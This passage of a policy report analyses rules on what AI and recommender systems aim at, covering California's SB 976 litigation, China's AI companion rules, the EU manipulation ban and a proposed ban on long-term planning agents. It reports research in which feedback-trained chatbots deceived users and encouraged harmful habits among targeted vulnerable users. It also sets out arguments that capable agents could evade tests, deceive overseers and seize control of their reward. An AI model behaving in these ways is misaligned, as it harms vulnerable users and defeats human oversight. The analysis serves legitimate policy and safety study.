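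All three timelines relied on information about the user, even if only the list of accounts the person followed. They differed in how they chose among the tweets, and the anger varied with that choice. A law aimed at this kind of harm would therefore be better if it specified the objective. SB 976 covers the engagement timeline, but it would also cover a timeline ranked by stated preferences, because a real platform would have to predict those preferences from stored information. However, the feed that SB 976 leaves available without parental consent is much like the chronological timeline, which was calmer than the engagement timeline.

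The audit provides less evidence about the harm California had in mind. It measured adults' reactions to single tweets at one point in time, not teenagers' sleep, depression or hours of use. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. It is also unclear whether the effects last. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility over periods of up to three months, though it could not detect whether ranking changes what people post.

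### Relabeling the objective

A legislature persuaded by the Twitter evidence might restrict "feeds that rank posts by how likely a minor is to engage with them", but YouTube, TikTok and Meta could each begin their defense by arguing that their feeds rank posts by something else. In its August ruling, the Northern District of California quotes a YouTube vice president saying that the company's system is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction". TikTok says it looks for the most "interesting and informative" videos, and Meta says it looks for the most relevant posts.

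YouTube's description may well be accurate, but nobody can observe satisfaction directly, so the company needs a proxy for it. If the proxy is people's answers to a survey, the objective differs from engagement, and the Twitter audit suggests that the feed would differ too. If the proxy is whether people come back the next day, the feed may not differ much. Suppose the company drops its old score and ranks posts by the probability that the user returns tomorrow. People who leave a comment tend to come back to read the replies, so the model might predict 0.50 for the piano performance and 0.55 for the rant. The teenager would still see the rant first, even though the company could truthfully say that it no longer counts comments.

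A careful drafter could define engagement as a list of actions, such as likes, comments, viewing time and return visits. A company could then add something to its score that is not on the list, such as the probability that the user would call the post worthwhile in a survey. Suppose that probability is 0.70 for the piano performance and 0.50 for the rant. With the original weights of 1, 10 and 1, the piano performance now scores 1.60 and the rant 1.76. The rant still ranks higher, but the company can claim that it balances engagement against satisfaction.

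The law could cover scores that use engagement "in whole or in part", but that would include a feed that ranks posts almost entirely by survey answers and uses likes only to break ties. If the law covered only feeds that rely mainly on engagement, companies and regulators would argue over how much engagement contributes to the ranking, as employers in New York City can argue over whether a hiring score counts for 30% or 31% of a decision.

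Relabeling does not work under SB 976. A company that ranks posts by a teenager's viewing history needs a parent's consent, whatever it calls the result. To fall outside the definition, it has to stop using that information, which is the change the law is meant to bring about. It can also persuade parents to consent or, until 2027, avoid learning how old its users are.

### Is a prediction speech?

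The companies challenging the law mainly argue that a feed is their own speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. An editor who selects other people's articles is exercising free speech, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court indicated that platforms do the same when they apply their own standards to remove or demote posts. But the Court expressly left open whether this extends to feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

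NetChoice sued over SB 976 in 2024. Davila, who also heard that case, refused to block the rules on feeds because NetChoice had not shown that most or all of the feeds covered by the law are expressive. He did block the law's limits on notifications and its requirement that companies publish how many minors use their services. The Ninth Circuit suspended the whole law while it considered NetChoice's appeal.

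In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit largely agreed with Davila. It reasoned that an algorithm that promotes the platform's own message is probably speech, while one that merely gives people what their behavior suggests they want probably is not. In the court's view, the more closely an algorithm follows the directions of human editors, the stronger its claim to protection. Since every company's algorithm is different, NetChoice could not argue the point for all its members at once. The court let stand a rule that makes minors' accounts private by default, but it blocked a rule against showing minors how many likes a post has. It treated the second rule as a restriction on the content of speech because the rule forbade companies to tell users a particular fact.

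Meta, TikTok and Google filed separate lawsuits that November. This time the Northern District of California had evidence about each company's system, and in August 2026 it again declined to block the rules on feeds. Davila reasoned that the First Amendment protects a collection of other people's posts only if the collection itself expresses something. Each company had argued that its feed conveyed some version of the message "we think you will find this interesting". He replied that the companies leave that judgment to a calculation based on the user's own history, which makes the feed "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests.

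The state's lawyers had compared a feed to a sentence with a blank: we are showing you ____ because we think you will like it. When a company bans nudity or hate speech, people fill in the blank by writing a rule that expresses a moral judgment, but when it personalizes a feed, an algorithm fills in the blank. In Davila's example, the algorithm shows a user a series of cat videos because she has watched such videos before, and the company's leaders don't need to have an opinion about cats.

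The companies objected that their employees make many decisions when building these systems, including the decision to maximize engagement. Davila answered that setting this goal does not express a message either. He was following an argument in EPIC's *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center and Law & Technology Scholars* (2026), which the privacy group and eighteen scholars submitted in support of the state. They argue that ranking algorithms evaluate users, not messages, and may therefore promote posts that the company says it does not want on its platform.

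Although the law never mentions engagement, the companies' objective was central to the law's defense in court. The statute defines its scope by the data a feed uses, and the court then asked what the companies use that data for. A platform that ranked posts by how well they fit its own political outlook would have a much better claim to First Amendment protection, even if it used the same viewing histories.

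### The case against the ruling

Meta compares its feeds to newspapers and bookstores. It argues that a state could not forbid editors to choose articles based on what local readers care about, or make bookstores shelve their books in random order. The newspaper comparison has some force, because a newspaper doesn't lose its First Amendment protection when it prints more football to please its readers. But newspaper editors read the articles and decide that they are fit to print, whereas an engagement score can put a post at the top of many users' feeds before anyone at Meta has seen it.

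The more difficult objection is that someone at the company set the weights and decided that a comment is worth ten likes. As Laufer and colleagues stress, choosing what to optimize is a value judgment, but that doesn't make it a message. A supermarket that gives the most shelf space to whatever sells best has also made a value judgment, and few shoppers would read the shelves as an opinion. The objection is stronger when the score also reflects the company's view of the posts themselves. If a platform subtracts points from posts that its staff would consider cruel, the final ranking reflects both an editorial judgment and a prediction about the user. Meta argues that there is no material difference between the two for First Amendment purposes.

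SB 976 defines feeds by the data they use, which helps the state here. A ranking penalty for cruel posts depends on the post and is the same for every reader, so a company can keep it under SB 976 and remove only the terms that depend on the user. A law against ranking by engagement would apply to the whole score, and a judge would have to decide whether that score was mainly the company's judgment or mainly a prediction of engagement.

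The ruling also assumes that the feed mirrors users' interests. The Twitter audit calls this into question, because Twitter's ranked feed gave people political tweets they liked less than the unranked ones. The feed is also less passive than "mirror" suggests, because changing the weight on comments would produce a different feed from the same user's history. The companies' argument is still weak, because if their message is that users will find the posts enriching, a score that counts comments is a poor way to express it.

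The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the law on behalf of teenagers and filed a joint brief with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation in September 2026. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, argues that the law keeps young people from using the internet to its full potential, because they need a parent's permission before a service may recommend other users' posts to them. Davila had rejected a similar argument from the companies, reasoning that minors can still search for anything on the platform.

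Searching only partly replaces recommendations. Rijo (2026) reports in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* that, according to TikTok's complaint, people in the United States uploaded more than 7 billion videos to the app in 2025. A 16-year-old who has never heard of bouldering will not search for it, and one who posts her own songs may find fewer listeners her age if their feeds no longer recommend posts by strangers. The EFF's objection would apply even if a feed were not the company's speech. It would be weaker against a law that restricted only ranking by engagement, because companies could still recommend posts to teenagers if they ranked them by something else.

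The companies appealed and asked Davila to suspend the rules during the appeal. Meta told the court that the rules would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Davila refused, as Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports, and in September the companies took the request to the Ninth Circuit. California replied in October that personalized feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" and harm children in many ways, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

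Rijo reports that in early November the appeal was still pending and the state could enforce the law. Davila's ruling is preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could show that the rules are unconstitutional. Unless a court intervenes, from January 1, 2027, a company will need a parent's consent to show a personalized feed to any Californian user it has not reasonably determined to be an adult.

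## Bans on designing for dependence or manipulation: China and the EU

SB 976 covers only feeds of users' posts, so a companion chatbot built to keep lonely teenagers talking probably falls outside it. China and the EU have each adopted a rule that addresses such aims directly. China forbids companies from making emotional dependence a goal of their service, and the EU bans AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions.

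### From nearly all chatbots to companions

On December 27, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that simulate human personality and engage users in "emotional interaction". Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, report that the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the American app Character.AI came up often in Chinese policy discussions. They point out that the draft could have covered nearly every public chatbot, since most chatbots talk like a person and will discuss a user's feelings when prompted.

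Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, proposed identifying emotional interaction by three signs in a system's behavior: it actively recognizes the user's emotions, the result affects its replies, and it writes in a "structured empathetic style". The rules would cover a conversation with two of the three. This functional definition has a loophole. A language model can pick up a user's mood from the text without a separate emotion-recognition step, so a company could remove that step, keep the warm style and argue that its chatbot shows only one sign.

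The final Interim Measures, which five agencies issued in April 2026, instead narrow the category of services they cover. The table compares the two texts, using the translations in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* and *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026).

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, in force since July 15, 2026 |
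|---|---|---|
| Interaction covered | Emotional | Continuous emotional |
| Named exclusions | None | Customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education, scientific research |
| Virtual partners or relatives for minors | Only with a guardian's consent | Forbidden |
| Virtual relatives for elderly users | Forbidden | No ban |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent | Separate consent for sensitive personal information only |
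| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The exclusions remove most of the draft's over-inclusion, but the Measures don't define when an interaction becomes "continuous". Suppose a student uses a homework tutor every evening and gradually starts telling it how lonely she is. The exclusions seem to apply only to services without continuous emotional interaction, so calling the product a tutor should not be enough to exempt it. But nobody has specified how many such evenings would count as continuous. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese university journal, propose defining the core concepts with a general description and a list of examples.

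The bans apply to companion apps regardless of how many users they have. A provider must assess the service's security and send a report to the provincial regulator when it launches the service, makes major changes, or passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The Measures probably don't apply to companies that serve Chinese users from abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

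Unless another law sets a penalty, the authorities can start with a warning or an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they must order it to stop the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $15,000. The fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. For a service with 100,000 monthly users, the highest fine is two yuan per user, so the order to stop is a much more serious threat. App stores must also act against apps that break the rules.

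### What a Chinese provider may not aim at

Article 10 of the Measures bans providers from having "service objectives" that include replacing users' social contact, controlling their minds or getting them hooked. The draft called these "design objectives". The final text also replaces "design" with "deployment" in its list of the stages of a service's life. If the translations are reliable, the change could matter for a company that designs a harmless companion and two years later tells its staff to make users more dependent.

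The Measures cover a service's effects on people as well as its aims. Article 8 forbids "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependence and harming their real relationships. It also forbids using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. These bans can apply even if the company had better intentions.

It is hard to tell whether a chatbot is adding companionship or replacing human contact. The Measures encourage providers to offer companionship to elderly people, and an 85-year-old widow may well talk to a chatbot for three hours a day. She may have spent that time with a neighbor before, or she may have had nobody to talk to. Her usage records would look the same either way, and nobody could tell from them what the company wanted.

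Some of the more specific duties are easier to check. After two hours of use, a provider must remind people how long they have been using the service, and it must let them leave when they ask to. *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), by the Chinese researcher Xin Yanyan, cites foreign studies of chatbots that make users feel guilty for ending a conversation. An inspector can test for this by saying goodbye a hundred times and counting the replies that pressure the user to stay. Xin thinks the Measures' broader principles still need translating into auditable design requirements.

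### The four conditions of the EU ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divides the ban into four conditions. An authority has to establish all four, as well as a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm.

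First, the ban applies only once someone places the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. Research before that point is exempt, so a developer may train a manipulative chatbot to study it.

The system must also use a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. An image that flashes too briefly for anyone to notice is subliminal. In the Commission's view, a technique is "purposefully manipulative" if it objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. The Commission's guidelines expressly include systems that learned to manipulate without anyone intending it, for example by gaming the human ratings they were trained on. They exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the developer took suitable precautions against any likely significant harm.

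A court may reject this reading. The guidelines are not binding, and they call for a narrow interpretation of the prohibitions because the fines are high. A company could argue that "purposefully" should be given its ordinary meaning.

The third condition is that the technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behavior. The technique must impair people's ability to make an informed decision so much that they decide something they otherwise would not have. The objective can belong to the developer or to the business using the system. According to the Commission, it can also be one of the system's own "implicit objectives", a phrase from the Act's definition of AI. A system can meet that definition with any objective, but under this condition the authority has to identify a particular one.

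If the authority relies on effect, it doesn't have to prove intent, and it can act before the effect occurs as long as the effect is likely. It normally considers how an average member of the targeted group would react, but if the manipulation is personalized, it may consider particular individuals instead.

Finally, the distorted behavior must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, but bruises and temporary discomfort are too minor to count. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot pushes some users to exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. The ban applies even if the developer didn't intend the harm, unless it took appropriate precautions.

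Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to the guidelines, loneliness is not such a situation, so a lonely adult usually has to rely on Article 5(1)(a). A company that violates either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU rule covers more kinds of product than the Chinese one, including work assistants and customer service bots, but it sets a higher threshold for harm. The Commission says the ban does not cover a companion app whose humanlike manner makes people use it more, if the app is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. An app that leaves a million people slightly more isolated would be a difficult case, because the number of people affected counts toward whether the harm is significant, but the effect on each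 person must still be material. In China, an authority that could prove the company wanted users to become dependent would not need to prove harm.

### Proving an aim and proving an effect

Suppose the managers of a companion app tell their engineers to raise average use from 40 minutes a day to 60. If a ban depends on the aim of the design, an authority would have to show that the managers wanted users to become dependent. The instruction shows only that they wanted more minutes, and the company can reply that people spend more time with a product they like. A memo proposing sad messages for users who try to leave would be much better evidence, but companies will soon learn not to write such memos.

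If the authority does find one, it can act before the app has harmed anyone. It doesn't have to prove what caused a user's troubles, and the company can't defend itself by showing that the sad messages didn't work. An aim test is therefore good at catching deliberate misconduct.

Under an effect test, the authority needs evidence about users. It might get the company to turn the sad messages off for a random half of 20,000 users. Suppose that six months later, 300 of the 10,000 who still received them have stopped seeing their friends, compared with 200 of the others. Chance would very rarely produce a difference this large, so the messages probably isolated about 100 people. This evidence might be enough under Article 5(1)(a), which covers likely harm. But it would be little help to a user trying to prove that the app had isolated her, because nobody can tell which 100 of the 300 were isolated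 by the messages.

The company can also argue that its messages were ordinary persuasion, which the guidelines permit if the company is open about what it is doing and respects people's choices. Or it can blame events in the user's life that it could not have known about. The guidelines accept this defence. They take into account whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it, so in practice the effect test resembles a test of negligence.

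In 2026 the EU adopted wording that makes this explicit. It added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented. They apply from December 2, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that they cover systems intended to generate such content, as well as systems for which it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose provider has not taken adequate safety measures.

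| Test | What the authority must show | What the company can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Aim (China, Article 10) | The company wanted to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent | It wanted satisfied users, and any dependence was a side effect |
| Effect (EU, Article 5(1)(a)) | A banned technique distorts decisions, or is likely to, and significant harm is at least reasonably likely | Users would have decided the same way, the harm is minor, or nobody could have foreseen it |
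| Foreseeable outcome (EU, December 2026) | The output is foreseeable and reproducible, and the safety measures are inadequate | The safety measures are reasonable, or the output was a one-off |

An inspector can try to reproduce an image by entering the same prompt again and seeing what comes out. Manipulation is harder to reproduce because it involves a change in someone's decisions. To avoid this problem, the drafter of a rule could name the conduct instead, such as encouraging a recovering addict to use drugs, which an inspector can test for without a real addict.

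### Chatbots trained to earn a thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot to please its users. Most developers pay people to rate a model's answers, but ratings from users are free and plentiful. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all of their test situations.

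The chatbot's only written objective was a good rating. The researchers used a second language model to play the user and rate each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, they treated the best-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

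| Situation | What raised the simulated user's rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful habit, as if to a therapist | Support for the habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something risky | Having tried it, which the simulation made enjoyable | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
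| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considers taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory closely so that no one notices. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after the same kind of training.

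In these first experiments every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Those whose profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful support, while those described as independent rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful support, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their habits while still treating everyone else properly.

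The team's summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, reports that the vulnerable users fared about equally badly whatever their share of the population. It suggests that the absolute number of examples may matter more than the percentage. If so, the concern is greatest for large companies, because a service with 50 million users would have 50,000 vulnerable ones even if they made up only 0.1% of the total.

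The word "gullible" in a profile might make vulnerable users too easy to identify, so the team tried subtler signals, this time with equal numbers of the two kinds of user. When the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, the chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than with the original profiles. In another version, the opening messages were identical, and the chatbot could tell users apart only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

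This kind of targeting is easy to miss. Suppose a chatbot encourages a harmful habit in nine out of ten conversations with 2% of its users and never with anyone else. Only 1.8% of all its conversations are harmful, and an inspector who reads 100 at random has a 16% chance of finding no harmful ones. Standard tests also missed the targeting in the experiments, where the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on tests for flattery and toxic language.

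The usual safeguards also had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings. But the assistant then learned to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea, which is harder to recognize as deception.

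All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the team concedes that parts of the setup are unrealistic. For instance, the booking tool always fails, and risky choices turn out well. The results show that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in real products. Williams and colleagues cite as partial support a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

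A milder problem did occur in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the part of training that kept flattery in check. The case shows that developers do train on such ratings and can be surprised by the result, though it is evidence of flattery rather than targeted manipulation.

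### When nobody intended the manipulation

An investigator who judged the therapy chatbot by its designers' aims would find nothing incriminating. The imagined company wanted satisfied users, and its engineers wrote code that rewarded high ratings. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll calls getting a thumbs-up "some kind of reasonable objective". The company's memos would not mention gullible users, because nobody there would know that the chatbot treated them differently.

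The investigator could instead ask what the chatbot was trying to do, as the Commission's guidelines allow. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before replying. The model was often willing to deceive users, but its reasoning nearly always described this as being for their own good. In an extreme case, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if they took methamphetamine, but the model reasoned that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug. Other research has found that such written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer, so the team draws no firm conclusion about intent. Inspecting trained models directly might one day settle the question, but regulators can't rely on it yet.

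The effect test works better here. A relapse into drug use is significant harm, and the chatbot's encouragement makes relapse more likely. The company could hardly claim the problem was unforeseeable, since the Commission warns in its guidelines that systems can game human feedback. The authority would have to use its option to consider particular individuals, because the average user gets good advice.

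The company's best defence would be to say, truthfully, that it had added safety examples, filtered the training data and passed the standard tests. But chatbots in these experiments could still manipulate people with much of this in place. An authority should therefore ask whether the company tested its chatbot on the kinds of user most open to influence. Williams and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily run such tests, because they require conversations like the ones used in training.

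In China, Article 10 would probably not apply because the aim it requires was missing. Article 8's ban on excessive catering and emotional manipulation might apply if the therapy chatbot offered continuous emotional interaction. The booking assistant would probably be exempt as customer service, even though it also deceived its users.

The draft might have made such training less common, because it required separate consent before a company could train on users' conversations. Singer and Sheehan expected the regulator to soften this rule, since almost all Chinese AI companies depend on the data. The final text requires consent only for sensitive personal information. Some of what people tell a companion will qualify, but a thumbs-up on its own probably won't.

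An aim test could still catch a company that discovers the manipulation and carries on. If its staff read complaints from the families of 40 users, find the pattern in the chat records and keep training on the same ratings because usage is rising, the company can no longer call the dependence an accident. An authority could reasonably infer that dependence has become an objective of the service. But by then the chatbot has already harmed those users, and a company that never reads its chat records is less likely to be caught than one that does.

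## A proposed ban on agents that plan over long horizons

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to manipulate people even though its imagined developer only wanted good ratings. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, raises a similar worry about much more capable systems, which it calls long-term planning agents, and concludes that nobody should build them yet. An agent is a program that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages. The team includes the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield.

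Michael Cohen, the lead author, discussed the definition of a long-term planning agent on a 2024 podcast from the Center for AI Policy. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to make plans and to favor whichever one it expects to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". The definition does not specify a technique or a goal. China's Measures target a particular aim, making users dependent, whereas Cohen and colleagues think almost any goal could become dangerous if a capable enough agent pursued it.

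### How a harmless goal could lead to harm

The proposal's main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize its reward. Because people control the reward and can withhold it, an agent that plans far ahead would expect to get more if it controlled the reward itself and nobody could take that control back.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the length of the plan matters. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 points for each day of honest work, but there is a 1% chance each night that its operators switch it off for good. It could instead try to seize control of the reward. The attempt has a 50% chance of success, after which the agent gets 1 point every day without interruption. If the attempt fails, the operators switch the agent off and it gets nothing. Over T days, honest work brings an expected

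0.9 × (1 − 0.99^T) / 0.01

points, and the attempt brings 0.5 × T.

| Days the agent plans for | Expected points from honest work | Expected points from seizing control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 23.4 | 15 |
| 365 | 87.7 | 182.5 |

Working is the better choice for an agent that plans a month ahead, but an agent that plans a year ahead does better by seizing control. The choice also depends on the agent's capability. If the attempt had only a 20% chance of success, it would bring 73 points on average over the year, and honest work would still be better. An agent could therefore behave well for a long time, then try to seize control once it became capable enough to expect success, even though its goal had not changed.

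The conclusion rests on assumptions that Cohen set out in an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. The agent must be at least as good as people at figuring out how the world works, and it must gather information whenever the benefit justifies doing so. It must be able to experiment with its own reward signal without giving up too much, and it must not rule out in advance that interfering with the signal would bring high reward. It must also have some available course of action that it could expect to end in a successful takeover.

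The easiest premise to attack is that an agent trained with rewards will pursue reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. People are another counterexample, since many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them whatever experiences they liked. Cohen admits that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain this. But he expects very capable agents to differ, because an agent that considers different possible sources of reward will usually collect more of it.

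That reply is reasonable for an ideal maximizer but less convincing for the systems companies train, which may learn goals as odd as running to the right. However, the argument doesn't depend entirely on reward. A robot whose learned goal is to reach a table can't get there if someone switches it off, so preventing a shutdown would help with that goal too. Cohen and colleagues hold that the incentive to deceive people and escape their control applies to long-term planning agents in general.

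### Why testing may not settle it

Companies usually respond to worries about a product by testing it. To learn whether an agent would escape human control, a tester has to give it a chance to escape. If the chance is real, the test could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. If the chance is fake, a capable agent may notice and behave well until its release.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent is dangerous, and that a dangerous agent would recognize 95% of tests and behave well in those. If the agent passes a test, the regulator should lower the estimate only to 0.475 / 0.975, or about 49%. More tests would help if the agent's chance of recognizing each one were independent of the others, but an agent that can recognize one simulated office can probably recognize others.

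Cohen accepts that testing agents by tricking them may work for years. He worries that it will stop working at the first agent that sees through the trick, and that hundreds of papers about earlier agents would then be irrelevant. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone for very capable agents, but a weaker reason to forbid building them now, since it leaves open how close we are to an agent that can see through the tests.

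### A ban that depends on compute

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They also propose mandatory reporting and strict government controls on the resources needed to build these agents. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers can show that such agents are safe. He thinks safe ones are possible in theory but says nobody knows how to make them.

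The ban needs the words "sufficiently capable" to exclude programs that plan over long periods but can do little else. A program that schedules maintenance at a power station might compare thousands of plans by their expected cost over thirty years. It fits the definition of a long-term planning agent almost perfectly, although it can only print a timetable.

Under the proposal, systems are "dangerously capable" if developers train them "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) points out that training compute is the only specific measure the proposal suggests for this. In the interview, Cohen calls compute a crude proxy. He suggests that regulators might become confident that nothing below a certain amount is dangerous, and puts that amount at 10 to the power of "20 something" or perhaps "30 something".

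The range is so wide that the proposal could ban almost nothing or most of the industry's leading products. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^30 FLOP would cost about $1.4 trillion, 100,000 times as much as one at the EU's threshold. The compute condition also has the same weaknesses as the frontier model laws, including the gap for distilled models.

In principle, the functional half of the rule still lets Cohen exempt a huge model that purely imitates people, which a compute threshold alone can't do. He thinks an imitator's actions will be about as competent as a person's, however much computation goes into predicting them. But he also thinks someone might retrain an imitator toward another goal and bring out abilities that imitation had hidden. Suppose one company uses 10^27 FLOP to train a permitted imitator and another uses 10^24 on reinforcement learning to turn it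 into an agent. The second company has added only 0.1% to the compute, so a regulator would have to count the compute used to train the imitator toward the agent's total.

The European think tank CFG defines the agents to be banned differently. Its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* describes long-term planning agents as systems capable of complex, multi-step strategies based on assigned rewards and on "self-generated internal goals" that their creators cannot see. This definition is based on what a system can do rather than what it is designed to do, and it adds the system's learned goals. CFG also recommends strict rules for models above 10^25 FLOP, but as a separate measure, so its ban on planning agents has no minimum size. A small agent that booked business trips could be banned if nobody could explain what goals it had learned.

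### Do the agents of 2026 fit the definition?

The best language-model agents can now finish software work that takes a skilled person a day or more. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the independent evaluation group METR, estimates the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

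A regulator could easily misuse METR's "time horizon" measure because its name resembles the "long time horizon" in the definition. METR's figure measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone or how far ahead it plans. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because the problems don't depend on one another.

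There is a good case that these agents fit the definition anyway. Developers use reinforcement learning to make them better at finishing long tasks, and the agents write plans, try them and revise them when something fails. The definition doesn't require any particular kind of search, so a plan written in English should count. In 2024 Cohen classed chatbots as reinforcement learners if their training included human ratings, though he called them "not very strong ones" because most of their ability came from imitating text. Reinforcement learning has since become much more important, beginning with reasoning models such as o1.

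The case against starts with the words "designed to". A developer can say that it designed its model to follow instructions, and that any plans belong to whoever gives those instructions. It can also say that a language model produces one token after another and may never compare one plan with another. LawZero's profile *Michael Cohen* limits the researcher's results to algorithms that explicitly look far ahead by consulting a learned model of the world. Nobody has shown that current language models do this in the sense his results require.

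The developer could also argue that its agents don't plan for long enough. If training rewards an agent at the end of a two-day task, nothing that happens afterward affects the reward. Cohen himself has proposed a safer agent that cares only about the reward within one episode. But his design also puts the agent and its user in a sealed room and ends the episode before the door opens, so nothing the agent does outside can bring it reward. A commercial agent with internet access isn't isolated in this way, and it may be able to do a lot of damage in two days.

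A finished agent product probably fits the definition, but it is less clear whether the language model inside it does. A court would find it artificial to say that a product sold to complete week-long projects was not designed to plan. If that reading is right, nearly every leading developer builds long-term planning agents, and the functional definition no longer distinguishes one frontier model from another. The proposal then works much like a ban on models above a compute threshold, and the exemption for imitators helps few companies at the frontier.

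Cohen expects false positives and thinks the world can't wait for a better boundary, so this doesn't refute the proposal. He may be right if an agent capable of taking over is one or two generations of AI away. If it is much further off, the ban would give up useful agents for little gain in safety. A regulator can't tell from the definition which is the case.

### Banning an outcome

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They define it by what it might cause, for example as "whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction". *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that nobody could enforce such a ban in time. If the law prohibits causing extinction, a court could be sure that someone had broken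 it only after humans were extinct and no courts were left.

The objection is too strong as stated, because the proposed wording is "could lead to", and laws often forbid creating a risk, as the EU's ban on manipulative AI does. The main difficulty is that a regulator would have to prove that a particular unreleased model could end humanity. The developer would call witnesses to say it couldn't, and neither side could test the claim.

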